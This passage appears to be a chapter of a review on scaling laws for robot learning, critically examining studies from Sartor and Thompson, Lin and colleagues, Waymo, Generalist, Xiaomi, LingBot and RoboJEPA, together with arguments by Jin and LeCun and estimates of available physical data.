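### The record up to 2024

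Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for measurements of scale and found them in only 13 percent. Twenty-six papers varied data, 22 varied model size, and one varied compute. Many comparisons had only two or three points.

Sartor and Thompson fitted the failure rate for each task or setting in these papers with a constant plus a power law. The exponents averaged 0.28 for data, 0.25 for model size and 0.14 for compute. Using the medians, which are lower, they calculated that doubling performance (halving the part of the failure rate above the constant) takes 24 times the data, 56 times the parameters or 736 times the compute.

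They concluded that robotics improves notably faster than language. But the language exponents they used, from Kaplan and colleagues, describe total loss, while their robotics fits separate out a floor. The refitted Chinchilla exponents (0.37 for data, 0.35 for model size and 0.18 for compute) also separate out a floor, and all are steeper than the robotics averages. Failure rate and loss in nats are different quantities anyway, so neither ranking deserves much weight.

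The fits are also less impressive than they look. A power law explained a median of 93 percent of the variation with data, compared with 60 percent for a straight line. But a power law with a constant has three adjustable values, and Sartor and Thompson accepted studies with as few as three points, so the curve could often pass through all of them. They also focused on the 87 percent of fits with exponents between 0 and −1, which leaves out cases where more resources made a robot worse.

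Their most useful finding is that more data reduced failures faster on tasks seen in training, where the data exponent averaged 0.39, than on unseen tasks, where it averaged 0.16. At those rates, halving the reducible failures takes about 6 times the data on seen tasks and about 88 times on unseen ones. These averages come from only 15 and 27 fits, respectively, but the gap between them is large.

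### Rooms and objects matter more than repetitions

Lin and colleagues ran a much more careful experiment, with over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The demonstrators used a hand-held gripper that records its own movements, which a robot arm can later reproduce. Because they didn't need a robot, they could work in many different places.

One task was to pour water from a bottle into a mug, and another was to put a computer mouse on its pad facing forward. For each task, the team recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these place-object pairs and tested every policy in eight new places with new objects. Testers gave up to three points for each step of the task, rescaled so that a perfect performance scored 1.

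The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of place-object pairs, and did the same when the team varied only the objects or only the places. Sartor and Thompson put the exponents between 0.45 and 0.84, so halving the shortfall takes about 2.3 to 4.7 times as many places or objects. This decline is far steeper than their own average for data, which they measure by the number of demonstrations.

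Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. The project's results therefore plateau when plotted against the number of demonstrations for a fixed set of pairs, but follow a power law when plotted against the number of pairs. A robotics team that recorded thousands of demonstrations in its own laboratory would see performance flatten and might wrongly conclude that imitation had reached its limit.

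The team tested the recipe on folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and in new places the resulting policies succeeded in 87.5 percent of towel trials and 90 percent of charger trials.

The fitted law is less well supported than the practical advice. Lin and colleagues fitted each line to six points, too few to support a constant, so they left it out and their formula has no floor. It predicts that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs. That figure seems too precise for an extrapolation to 37 times the largest run, and the team did not test it. The team also trained each policy on only one task.

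The study also includes a small test of model size on the water-pouring task. Enlarging the pretrained image encoder in two steps raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then 0.90. A large encoder trained from scratch scored 0.03. Enlarging the network that generates the movements did not help, with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83 as it grew.

### Driving, where data are plentiful

A car with the right sensors records a demonstration whenever someone drives it. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of human driving from the robotaxi company Waymo. It is the closest counterpart to the Chinchilla study for a machine that moves.

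A separate perception system locates the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and the model receives these locations rather than camera images. From the past five seconds of this data, the model predicts the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. It represents each movement as one of a fixed set of tokens, so its loss, as in a language model, measures how little probability it gave the actual next token.

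The team trained 84 models of 0.9 to 118 million parameters at seven compute budgets. The lowest loss at each budget followed a power law plus a constant. As compute C increased, the best model size grew as C^(0.63 ± 0.08) and the best number of training examples as C^(0.44 ± 0.06). New compute should therefore go mainly into larger models, whereas Tong and colleagues found the opposite for images.

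Even so, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same compute. Driving models start much smaller, so even if they grow as C^0.63 and language models as C^0.50, closing the gap would take roughly 10¹³ times more compute. Driving models should stay comparatively small, which suits the computer in a car. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that they are smaller because driving needs less stored knowledge than language, and because most driving is uneventful, so the training data must include a lot of it to cover rare situations.

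It is unclear whether the fitted constant is a real lower limit. The team suspects that several features of its own setup contribute to it, including the simplified description of the scene and the limited dataset. Consecutive training examples also share 14.5 of their 16 seconds, so the 541 million examples contain much less information than the same number of non-overlapping ones would.

The most valuable part of the study is a test in simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next. The team briefly retrained each model to follow a route, then had it drive for 30 seconds at a time among recorded and simulated road users. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, along a curve similar to the one for loss.

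Earlier driving studies often found that lower prediction error did not produce better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models with different designs, whereas theirs changed only scale. Their study is therefore good evidence that a lower imitation loss can improve behaviour when nothing else changes. None of their tests took place on a road, and they warn that their compute range, a little over two orders of magnitude, is too narrow to show that driving performance follows a power law.

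The study also tested whether models could learn to drive by watching other road users. Models trained only on these observations could predict the test car's movements, and ten observed miles were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations. All the observations came from Waymo's own vehicles, so footage from elsewhere may be less useful.

### Generalist's fitted law

Robot arms had nothing like Waymo's supply of data until companies began collecting it on purpose. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist introduced a model called GEN-0, trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The announcement, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, gives a fitted law for action error after further training on a particular kind of task:

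L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

D is the number of recorded action sequences in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants for each set of tasks. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so its predicted error approaches zero as D grows. But some error must remain if two competent people would fold the same shirt differently.

Generalist also reports that models with 1 billion parameters stopped absorbing new data early in training, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. It calls this ossification and describes the change as a phase transition. The Chinchilla formula may offer a more ordinary explanation. In that formula, a model of fixed size levels off as data grow, at the irreducible loss plus a penalty for its size, and a smaller model levels off sooner. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether the 1-billion-parameter models leveled off at a higher loss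 than the larger models' curves imply for that size.

Outsiders can't check this. The company's text gives no values for α or D_c, and its chart shows compute only relative to the 7-billion-parameter run. Generalist says it confirmed the trend on real robots with blind comparisons and kept the pretraining and task data separate. Those are sensible precautions, but the recordings are private and no one else has repeated the experiment.

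One published table does contain exact numbers, and in it the ranking of datasets depends on the error measure. The company Generalist pretrained models on eight datasets and compared them by squared error and by a second measure, which rewards a policy for staying close to what the demonstrator did. On tasks needing dexterity, the dataset with the worst squared error came second best on the other measure. A company that chose data using a scaling law for squared error might therefore buy the wrong data.

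In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, trained on half a million hours of data. With about one hour of robot data per task, it succeeded 99 percent of the time on average, compared with 64 percent for GEN-0 and 19 percent for a model without pretraining. These figures match the averages for the three tasks that the company reports separately: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99 percent.

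These results are impressive, but changes in method probably account for most of the improvement, so the results should not be read as points on a scaling curve. The failure rate fell from 36 to 1 percent while the data less than doubled. If data alone had caused that, the scaling exponent would be nearly 6, about seven times the steepest one in the study by Lin and colleagues. Generalist credits the improvement partly to more data and compute and partly to new training methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and changes in how the model runs.

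### Xiaomi's tests in unfamiliar rooms

The most informative scaling test of a general-purpose robot policy so far comes from *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a July technical report by the electronics company Xiaomi. It describes a VLA model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. Because that was too much footage for people to describe by hand, a vision-language model wrote descriptions of how the objects and grippers moved in each short clip. Xiaomi then trained the model on about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots, to control robots' bodies and follow ordinary instructions.

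To save compute, the team used only about 20,000 of the 100,000 hours for the scaling tests. They trained a model with 5.1 billion parameters on 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 percent of that subset (2,500 to 20,000 hours). Action error on held-out recordings was lower with more data. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the error fell and then rose again, a sign that the model had begun to memorise its training recordings, so the team stopped those runs early. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the error fell throughout training.

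The team also trained models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on the full 20,000 hours. Larger models had lower action error, but model size made less difference than the amount of data. The report concludes that data was the main bottleneck.

The team then gave each model the same further training and tested it on a robot, in rooms and with objects that were new to it. The training data included all four test tasks, which were putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa.

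| Model | Pretraining on actions | Success in unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion parameters | None | 26% |
| 5.1 billion parameters | 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 5.1 billion parameters | 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 5.1 billion parameters | 20,000 hours | 75% |
| 2.6 billion parameters | 20,000 hours | 61% |
| 10.5 billion parameters | 20,000 hours | 79% |

These results support the claim that gains from scaling pretraining carry over to real robots. Even 2,500 hours of data doubled the success rate, although the model had begun to overfit on that amount.

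The robot results also complicate the conclusion about data. An eightfold increase in data added 22 percentage points, or about 7 per doubling, while a fourfold increase in model size added 18, or about 9 per doubling. Model size therefore mattered at least as much as data on the robot, even though it mattered less for action error. The larger models also had larger backbones, which may encode more information about household objects. That could help in an unfamiliar room without reducing average action error much. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

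Xiaomi (2026) says on its project page that the gains show "no signs of saturation". The failure rate did keep falling, but slowly, from 47 percent at 2,500 hours of data to 31 percent at 10,000 and 25 percent at 20,000. These figures fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.30, close to Sartor and Thompson's average for data. At that rate, halving the failures would take about ten times the hours. If the trend continued with no floor, cutting failures from 25 percent to 1 percent would take around 800 million hours, or some 90,000 years of continuous recording.

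Three points are too few to support such a long extrapolation, and a better recipe would change the line, as GEN-1 seems to have done, so the extrapolation is not a forecast. It does show that performance can keep improving but much too slowly to produce a reliable household robot.

Xiaomi's project page links to code and a trained model, which outsiders can test. Repeating the scaling tests would also require the recordings. The tests stopped at 20,000 hours, so they don't show how much the other 80,000 hours contributed.

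### How far the curves reach

LingBot-VLA provides a second test at a similar scale, with data from teleoperation instead of hand-held grippers. Wu and colleagues increased the pretraining data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, recorded on nine kinds of two-armed robot. Average success on 25 tasks kept rising on each of the three kinds of robot tested, with no sign of levelling off. The team calls this a scaling law but fits no formula to it.

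On a benchmark of 100 tasks, with 130 demonstrations per task on each type of robot, the best version of LingBot-VLA succeeded in only 17 percent of trials. The strongest of three competing models managed 13 percent. Xiaomi's 75 percent and LingBot's 17 percent both come from real robots and about 20,000 hours of pretraining, so most of the difference probably lies in the tasks, and success rates are hard to interpret without knowing what those tasks were.

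The table shows how much of each curve researchers have measured. GEN-0 is missing because Generalist did not state its range in usable units.

| Study | What increased | Largest value divided by smallest | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Places and objects | 32 | Scores on a robot |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Compute | Over 100 | Loss and simulated driving |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Hours of data | 8 | Action error and success on a robot |
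| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Parameters | 4 | Action error and success on a robot |
| Wu and colleagues | Hours of data | About 7 | Success on a robot |

The robot-arm studies cover at most one and a half orders of magnitude, compared with more than seven for some trends in text. Over a range as narrow as a factor of eight, many curves look like a power law, including some that are about to flatten.

Only the driving study measured the best performance achievable at each compute budget. The others increased data or model size while holding the rest fixed, so a forecaster can't use them to predict a robotics company's error rate in 2030 from its compute alone. The forecaster would also need to know how many hours of demonstrations the company will have recorded by then, and in how many different places. Those hours may grow much more slowly than compute because demonstrations are expensive to collect.

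Most of these results also come from companies with a product to promote, which is a reason for caution about the exact figures and the choice of tasks. It is a weaker reason to doubt that more varied data helps, since separate groups using different robots and collection methods all found that it did.

### Can pretraining prepare a robot for a new place?

Jun Jin of the University of Alberta rejects the idea that these curves lead to a general-purpose robot. Jin (2026) made the case in a talk in May and at length in an essay, *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*. He accepts that pretraining helps but claims that no amount of it is sufficient.

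The argument starts from the observation that a small change in the world can greatly change the control problem. A slippery handle, a worn gripper or a person walking through the room can make a practised movement the wrong one. Such changes are normal in use, so every deployment is partly out of distribution. Jin adds that the world is far larger than any robot's memory or training set and keeps changing, so a fixed dataset can never cover it. In his view, reinforcement learning after pretraining does not solve the problem if engineers have to repeat it for each new situation. He argues that experience has to scale, with the robot continuing to learn from its own successes, mistakes and corrections after it starts work.

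Jin considers it unproven that scale makes robots perform qualitatively better in situations unlike their training data. He distinguishes this strong claim about scaling from the weak one that average scores improve.

The tests in unseen rooms count against part of this. Xiaomi's extra hours of recordings raised success in new rooms from 26 to 75 percent, but they should have done little if variation between homes defeated pretraining. Lin and colleagues reached about 90 percent in new places on two tasks, with data for both collected in a single afternoon. A new room with a new object is out of distribution in Jin's sense, and in both studies robots handled this better when their training data was more varied.

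But a new room is one of the milder changes on his list, and Xiaomi tested tasks that the model had already practised on real robots. Performance drops when the task itself is new. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports success rates of 80 percent on single skills, 57 percent on familiar combinations of skills and 32 percent on combinations that were not in the training data. The previous best on the new combinations was 15 percent.

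In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. The demonstration goes into the model's 30-second memory. Average success over ten short tasks was 59 percent, rising to 83 percent after very brief training on five minutes of data per task. Generalist says that it did not train the model to do this and that the ability emerged from pretraining.

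If other groups can reproduce that, pretraining can give a robot some ability to adapt, as well as a stock of fixed skills. That would weaken Jin's case that a pretrained model is only a starting point, but it would not refute it. The tasks were simple, and the model loses whatever it picks up from a demonstration when the 30 seconds are over, so a robot that had learned that a drawer sticks would later have to learn it again.

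The evidence supports Jin's argument about cost better than the one about impossibility. None of these studies found a point where more varied data stopped helping in new places. But at Xiaomi's rate, each halving of failures takes ten times as many recordings, so a company might reasonably decide that letting robots learn on the job is cheaper.

He also proposes a more direct test of his claim. A robot would work through one long, continuous stream of situations in which objects, goals and the behaviour of its own body change without warning. Nobody would tell it when a new task had begun or tidy up after its mistakes. Researchers would measure whether each change hurts its performance less as it gains experience. The scaling studies here all used separate trials of known tasks, so they can't settle whether a policy with fixed parameters would keep up with such changes.

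## Models that predict the physical results of actions

An action-conditioned world model predicts what a robot's cameras would see after a given movement. A planner can try many movements inside the model and pick the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot then needs only a description of the finished state, which can be a single photograph, instead of a demonstration of the task to copy.

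Researchers have measured how models that predict the physical results of actions scale over nearly four orders of magnitude of compute, a much wider range than for any robot-arm policy.

### From prediction to action

*RoboJEPA*, which researchers at Meta and the Mila institute published in October 2026, trains world models on recorded 16-frame clips, along with the robot's actions and the positions of its arm and gripper. The team reused an encoder from earlier work on video without training it further. The encoder divides each frame into 300 patches and describes each patch with 1,664 numbers, called features. The predictor receives the features so far and the next action, and outputs the features of the next frame. Its loss is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual features.

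Half of the training loss comes from predicting one step ahead from real frames. For the other half, the predictor receives only the beginning of the clip and the list of actions, and bases each new prediction on its earlier ones. This trains it to tolerate its own errors, which would otherwise compound.

To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal. On the real robot, it then draws 4,096 random sequences of five actions, predicts the result of each, and measures how far the final predicted features are from the goal's. It keeps the 20 closest sequences and draws the next 4,096 from a distribution centred on them. After 15 rounds (10 for later plans), the robot carries out the first two actions, then the cameras take new images and the search starts again, with the frequent new images limiting the effect of a bad prediction.

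### LeCun's argument for world models

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of this design. He argues that an AI system needs a model of the consequences of its actions to act competently in the physical world, and that larger language models won't provide one. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* traces his ideas to a 2022 position paper and reports that he left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs, to pursue them.

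Yann LeCun argues that a system can't plan well if it can't predict what its actions will do, because it has no good way to choose between them. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he called language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

LeCun also argues that the physical world is harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to each token in a fixed list. Camera data are continuous and noisy, and AMI Labs considers much of such data unpredictable. When a robot slides a glass across a steel sink, a model may be able to predict where the glass will stop but not every glint on the metal. If the loss includes the glints, the lowest loss the model can reach is higher. LeCun proposes predicting abstract features that leave such details out,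 an approach he calls joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). RoboJEPA follows this approach.

Yann LeCun cites what machines still can't do as evidence that current methods fall short. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. This is good evidence that people learn more than machines from each hour of experience, but it doesn't show that world models would close the gap. Waymo's study found that models copying human drivers also improved with compute.

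The planning argument is stronger, but it doesn't rule out language models. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system that used a language model with 33 billion parameters to predict in words the results of possible steps. Combined with a planning algorithm, it generated better plans than GPT-4 did by reasoning step by step. The survey adds that such systems are unreliable on tasks that need physical understanding, so they are better suited to deciding what to do next in a kitchen than how to grip a wet plate.

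Vision-language-action policies challenge LeCun's view more directly because they control robots, even in unfamiliar rooms, without searching through predicted outcomes. He could fairly reply that text and images from the web were not enough for Xiaomi's policy, which did badly in unfamiliar rooms without pretraining on recorded actions.

Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes LeCun as saying that human-level AI will not come from "just scaling up LLMs". This is narrower than the general scepticism about scaling that people sometimes attribute to him. If he is right, a forecaster can't extend the scaling curve for language models to robots, but a world model trained on physical data could still scale well. He has a large financial stake in that possibility, as his company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars.

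### Power laws from a video game

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure such curves carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*. They used 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, a video game in which two teams of four fight. The recordings include the images and the players' controller inputs, so the same data can train a world model or an imitation policy.

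Both tasks produced power laws, but the best split of compute between model size and data varied widely. The table gives the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute. Pearce and colleagues estimated this exponent from the envelope of their training curves and from a fitted formula like Chinchilla's.

| Task and image encoding | Exponent from the envelope | Exponent from the formula |
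|---|---|---|
| World model, 256 tokens per image | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| World model, 540 tokens per image | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Imitation, 540 tokens per image | Not measurable | 0.32 |
| Imitation, one list of numbers per image | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The first row matches Chinchilla's equal split between model size and data. With more tokens per image, more of any new compute should go into the world model's size. For an imitation policy with the same architecture and encoding, most of the new compute should go into data.

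Pearce and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks partly to how much the model learns from each image. Each recorded step contains 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens. The world model's loss counts the image tokens, while the policy's loss counts only the action tokens, which make up 3 percent of the total. Actions are also less specific, because a player may run straight ahead to chase an enemy or to escape one. To test this explanation, the team trained tiny language models on Shakespeare. When the loss counted only one character in 16, and the model only had to predict which of two groups that character belonged to, the exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

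The encoding also affects the exponent for text. In another small experiment, it was 0.44 with ordinary word fragments and 0.66 with single characters. That difference is larger than most of the differences between text and images in the studies of multimodal models.

The imitation results are less certain. When each image is represented by one list of numbers, larger models come out ahead using the envelope, but more data comes out slightly ahead using the formula. For the tokenised policy, an exponent of 0.32 means that ten times the compute should roughly double the best model size. Yet Pearce and colleagues report a best size of 2 million parameters at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 11 million at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a more than fivefold increase.

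The world-model law did better when the team tested it by training a model of 894 million parameters with ten times the compute of any run used in the fit. The model's loss, size and data came close to the predictions. The team also found power laws in a much smaller dataset, 14 days of recordings from a real robot arm. However, a game repeats the same maps and follows the same programmed physics, which probably makes it easier to predict than a kitchen.

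### RoboJEPA's curved law

*RoboJEPA* extends this work to real robots on a much larger scale. The team combined 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines and humanoids. The collection has 15,022 hours of video, counting each camera separately, and 6,692 hours of recorded action. They trained predictors of eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using 2 × 10¹⁹ to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP.

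They tested every model in scenes that were not in its training data, some recorded with a real arm and some from simulated kitchens. The error was the average over nine predicted steps. The lowest error at each level of compute C followed this law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

E is again the irreducible error, A, α and γ are constants, and the exponent changes with compute. Taking logarithms of the reducible part gives:

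ln(L − E) = ln A + α ln C − γ(ln C)²

The squared term turns the usual straight line on logarithmic axes into a parabola, whose slope at any point is α − 2γ ln C. For the real arm, α is 1.91 and γ is 0.02308. At 10²⁰ FLOP the slope is about −0.22, and halving the reducible error at that slope would take about 25 times the compute. At 10²² FLOP the slope is about −0.43, and halving the error at that slope would take about five times the compute.

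The total error does not show the accelerating progress that this suggests. The next table uses the published constants for the real arm, which are rounded, so the last digit is approximate. The final row extrapolates beyond the largest run.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible error, curved law | Total error, curved law | Total error, plain power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.070 | 0.288 | 0.286 |
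| 10²¹ | 0.038 | 0.256 | 0.255 |
| 10²² | 0.016 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 10²³ | 0.005 | 0.223 | 0.219 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.001 | 0.219 | 0.208 |

Up to 10²² FLOP, the two laws describe almost the same curve, but the curved law puts the floor at 0.218 and the plain law puts it at 0.182. Subtracting a higher floor leaves a smaller remainder, which has to shrink proportionally faster to fit the same curve. The curved law's steep slope is therefore partly a result of its high floor, and the law predicts less improvement from further compute than the plain law does. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the total error by less than the one before.

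The team fitted both laws to models of up to 2 billion parameters and used them to predict the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion. The curved law's predictions were off by an average of 0.0006 on the real arm and 0.0014 in simulation, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0037 for the plain law. The curved law was also more accurate than two more elaborate formulas, including a broken power law. A difference of 0.0006 is about 0.3 percent of the total error, but a much larger share of the small reducible part.

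The team chose the curved law from four candidates because it predicted the large models best, so those models were not a fully blind test of it. Predicting a still larger model in advance would be better evidence. The formula also can't hold below about 10¹⁸ FLOP, where its slope becomes positive, which would mean that a little more training makes a model worse. It describes the measured range well, but there is no known mechanism behind the curve.

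### How firm is the floor?

The team says that its models are close to saturation with the present data and training method. Among the types of scaling breakdown, this is an approaching plateau. A shortage of available compute did not cause it, since the largest run used only about a sixth as much compute as Chinchilla's training did in 2022.

Repeated data may be one cause of the floor. The paper's conclusion mentions several passes over a fixed collection, but an appendix describes single-pass training. Each training step covers 768 clips of 16 frames, so the 300,000 steps used to train one of the 8-billion-parameter models cover 3.7 billion frames. At five frames per second, that is about 200,000 hours of video, and the collection holds 15,022 hours, so repetition seems likely. New recordings might therefore lower the floor where a larger predictor would not, as the team also expects.

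The team originally trained the models to predict only two steps ahead on their own output. They then retrained them for the last part of training with ten steps and some higher-resolution images. This used about three times as much compute per step for the largest model, but beyond roughly 10²¹ FLOP it gave a lower error for the same total compute. The fitted floor also fell. Because the team changed the prediction length and the resolution together, their separate effects are unknown.

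The choice of encoder mattered even more. With the project's first encoder, V-JEPA 2, larger predictors often collapsed during training, and adding data sometimes made training unstable. With its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, these problems disappeared and the smooth curve appeared. The two encoders are about equally good at recognising what an image or video shows, but V-JEPA 2.1 is much better at locating things in a scene, with roughly half the error in estimating depth and twice the score in outlining objects. However, it does worse on a test of intuitive physics, scoring 58.8 percent compared with 66.0 percent for V-JEPA 2.

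The team suspects that robot world models need detailed spatial features to scale. That is plausible but untested, since the encoders also differ in size and training. It does expose a risk in LeCun's design, which leaves out unpredictable detail. This helps only if the encoder keeps the details that matter for the task, because a predictor can't recover a cup's position from features that don't contain it. A group that tested only the first encoder might have reported that robot world models do not scale.

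### The order in which abilities appeared

The team also tested planning in simulated kitchens that the models had not seen. Abilities appeared in this order as training compute increased:

| Task | Compute at which it began to work |
|---|---|
| Move the empty gripper to a target position | About 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Move to a target while holding an object | About 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Reach around a kitchen appliance | About 10²¹ FLOP, levelling off near 10²² |
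| Push an object across the counter | About 10²² FLOP |

The order makes physical sense because moving through empty space requires the model to predict only how its own arm responds, while pushing also requires it to predict that contact will move something else. In the pushing test, the robot's arm starts and ends in the same position, so only the object's position differs between the first image and the goal. No model succeeded below about 10²² FLOP, even though success meant only that the object moved towards its target.

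Part of the order may come from the planning instead of the physics. The first two tasks require planning one step ahead, and the last two require five. To reach around an appliance, the arm must first move away from the straight line to its goal, so a small error in a long prediction can ruin the plan.

Results on the obstacle task also show how much a threshold depends on the training method. Models trained on two-step predictions improved only loosely with compute, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. With training on ten-step predictions, larger models did consistently better, though those below 300 million parameters still tended to get stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. Much of the weak link between loss and task success in the two-step results came from a mismatch between how the models were trained and how they were used, which a forecaster who saw only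 those results could have missed.

Learning to push things took 10²² FLOP, about a sixtieth of Chinchilla's compute, but a better encoder or more varied recordings could reduce that amount. Prediction error can fall smoothly for a long time before a particular skill appears.

### Results on a real arm

The team then tested the models on a real Franka arm, a common research robot, without further training for the tasks. The planner controlled the gripper's position and whether it was open, but not its angle. The table gives success rates for six of the eight sizes and for π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence.

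| Model | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Grasping and lifting clearly improved with size. Small models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while larger ones recovered better from a poor first attempt. The trend for pick-and-place is much weaker. According to the test protocol, each RoboJEPA model had 30 trials per task, so the pick-and-place success rates of 27 and 17 percent represent 8 and 5 successes, a difference that chance could easily produce. These results compare the most heavily trained model of each size, so they don't separate the effect of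 parameters from that of compute.

On pick-and-place, π0.5 succeeded about twice as often as the largest RoboJEPA model, but it did far worse on the other two tasks. These results are weak evidence about which design is better, because the systems were trained and tested differently. RoboJEPA was given a photograph of the desired result, which contains more exact information than the written instruction given to π0.5. π0.5 was trained last on recordings from the same type of robot setup, while RoboJEPA learned from those recordings as part of a larger mixture. The two systems also sent different kinds of commands to the arm. The team suspects that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot data, which would be a weakness in following instructions more than in handling objects.

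The results show that a world model can control a real robot arm from a single goal image, and that a larger model usually does it better. They don't support LeCun's stronger claim that physical competence requires a world model. Testing that claim would require comparing a policy with a world model, both trained on the same recordings with the same compute and given goals in the same form.

It would also have to count the compute used while the robot is working. Each new plan requires testing 4,096 five-action sequences in each of ten rounds, or 204,800 predictions in total. At about 600 tokens per prediction and two operations per parameter per token, the largest model needs roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per plan. A trial of 20 actions needs ten such plans, so it uses about as much compute as the team's smallest training run. Planning takes several seconds even when many processors share the work,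 and the compute per plan grows with the size of the model.

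## How much physical data exists and what more would cost

Even if the standard scaling law holds exactly, adding compute can stop improving a robot model when there are too few recordings to train it on.

### A plateau without a broken law

In the usual formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is the loss, N is the model size and D is the amount of data. If D stays fixed while N grows, A/N^α shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^β. Compute keeps rising, so a plot of loss against compute levels off.

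The table applies the refitted Chinchilla constants to text models with two fixed amounts of data. Model size increases tenfold from one row to the next.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 2.031 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.929 | 1.931 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.909 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.900 | 1.866 |
| Unlimited | 1.892 | 1.850 |

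With 1.4 trillion tokens, each tenfold increase in compute closes 55 percent of the remaining gap to the lowest loss any model could reach on that dataset, and the last tenfold increase in the table lowers the loss by only 0.009. With ten times the data, a model trained with 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP gets below that limit. The larger dataset helps only when there is enough compute to use it, however. At 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP it gives a higher loss than the smaller one, because the budget allows a model of only 7 billion parameters.

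The slope of the reducible loss against compute falls from 0.18 in the first row to 0.03 in the fourth, although no constant in the formula has changed. The middle column alone could be mistaken for evidence that the scaling law has broken down. Training the largest model on more data would test whether it has. If the loss then falls as the formula predicts, the law still holds and the model was short of data. Extra passes over the same recordings are a poor substitute for new data, as the experiments with repeated images and audio showed.

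### The supply of text, video and robot recordings

Text models are still some way from this limit. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of text good enough for training, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 50 times the largest run in a list that Epoch AI compiled in August 2025.

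The institute's paper *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised) estimates that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion tokens of video, but gives no range for either. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that images, video and sound could plausibly triple the data available for training. It expected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, a range that allows for uncertainty about quality and repetition.

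Very little of this material shows which movements produced what the camera recorded. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *EgoDex* that dexterous manipulation has no internet-scale dataset, so companies have to record their own. Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages, had gathered 200,000 hours of data by the time of an MIT seminar. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data, collected more than 100,000 hours within a year. The table compares these collections with the large datasets used in the imitation studies.

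| Collection | What it contains | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, for GEN-1 | Mostly people handling objects | 500,000 | 57 |
| Waymo | Human driving | 447,000 | 51 |
| Ambi Robotics | Robots sorting packages | 200,000 | 23 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, pretraining | People using hand-held grippers | Over 100,000 | 11 |
| Scale AI | Real-world robotics data | Over 100,000 | 11 |
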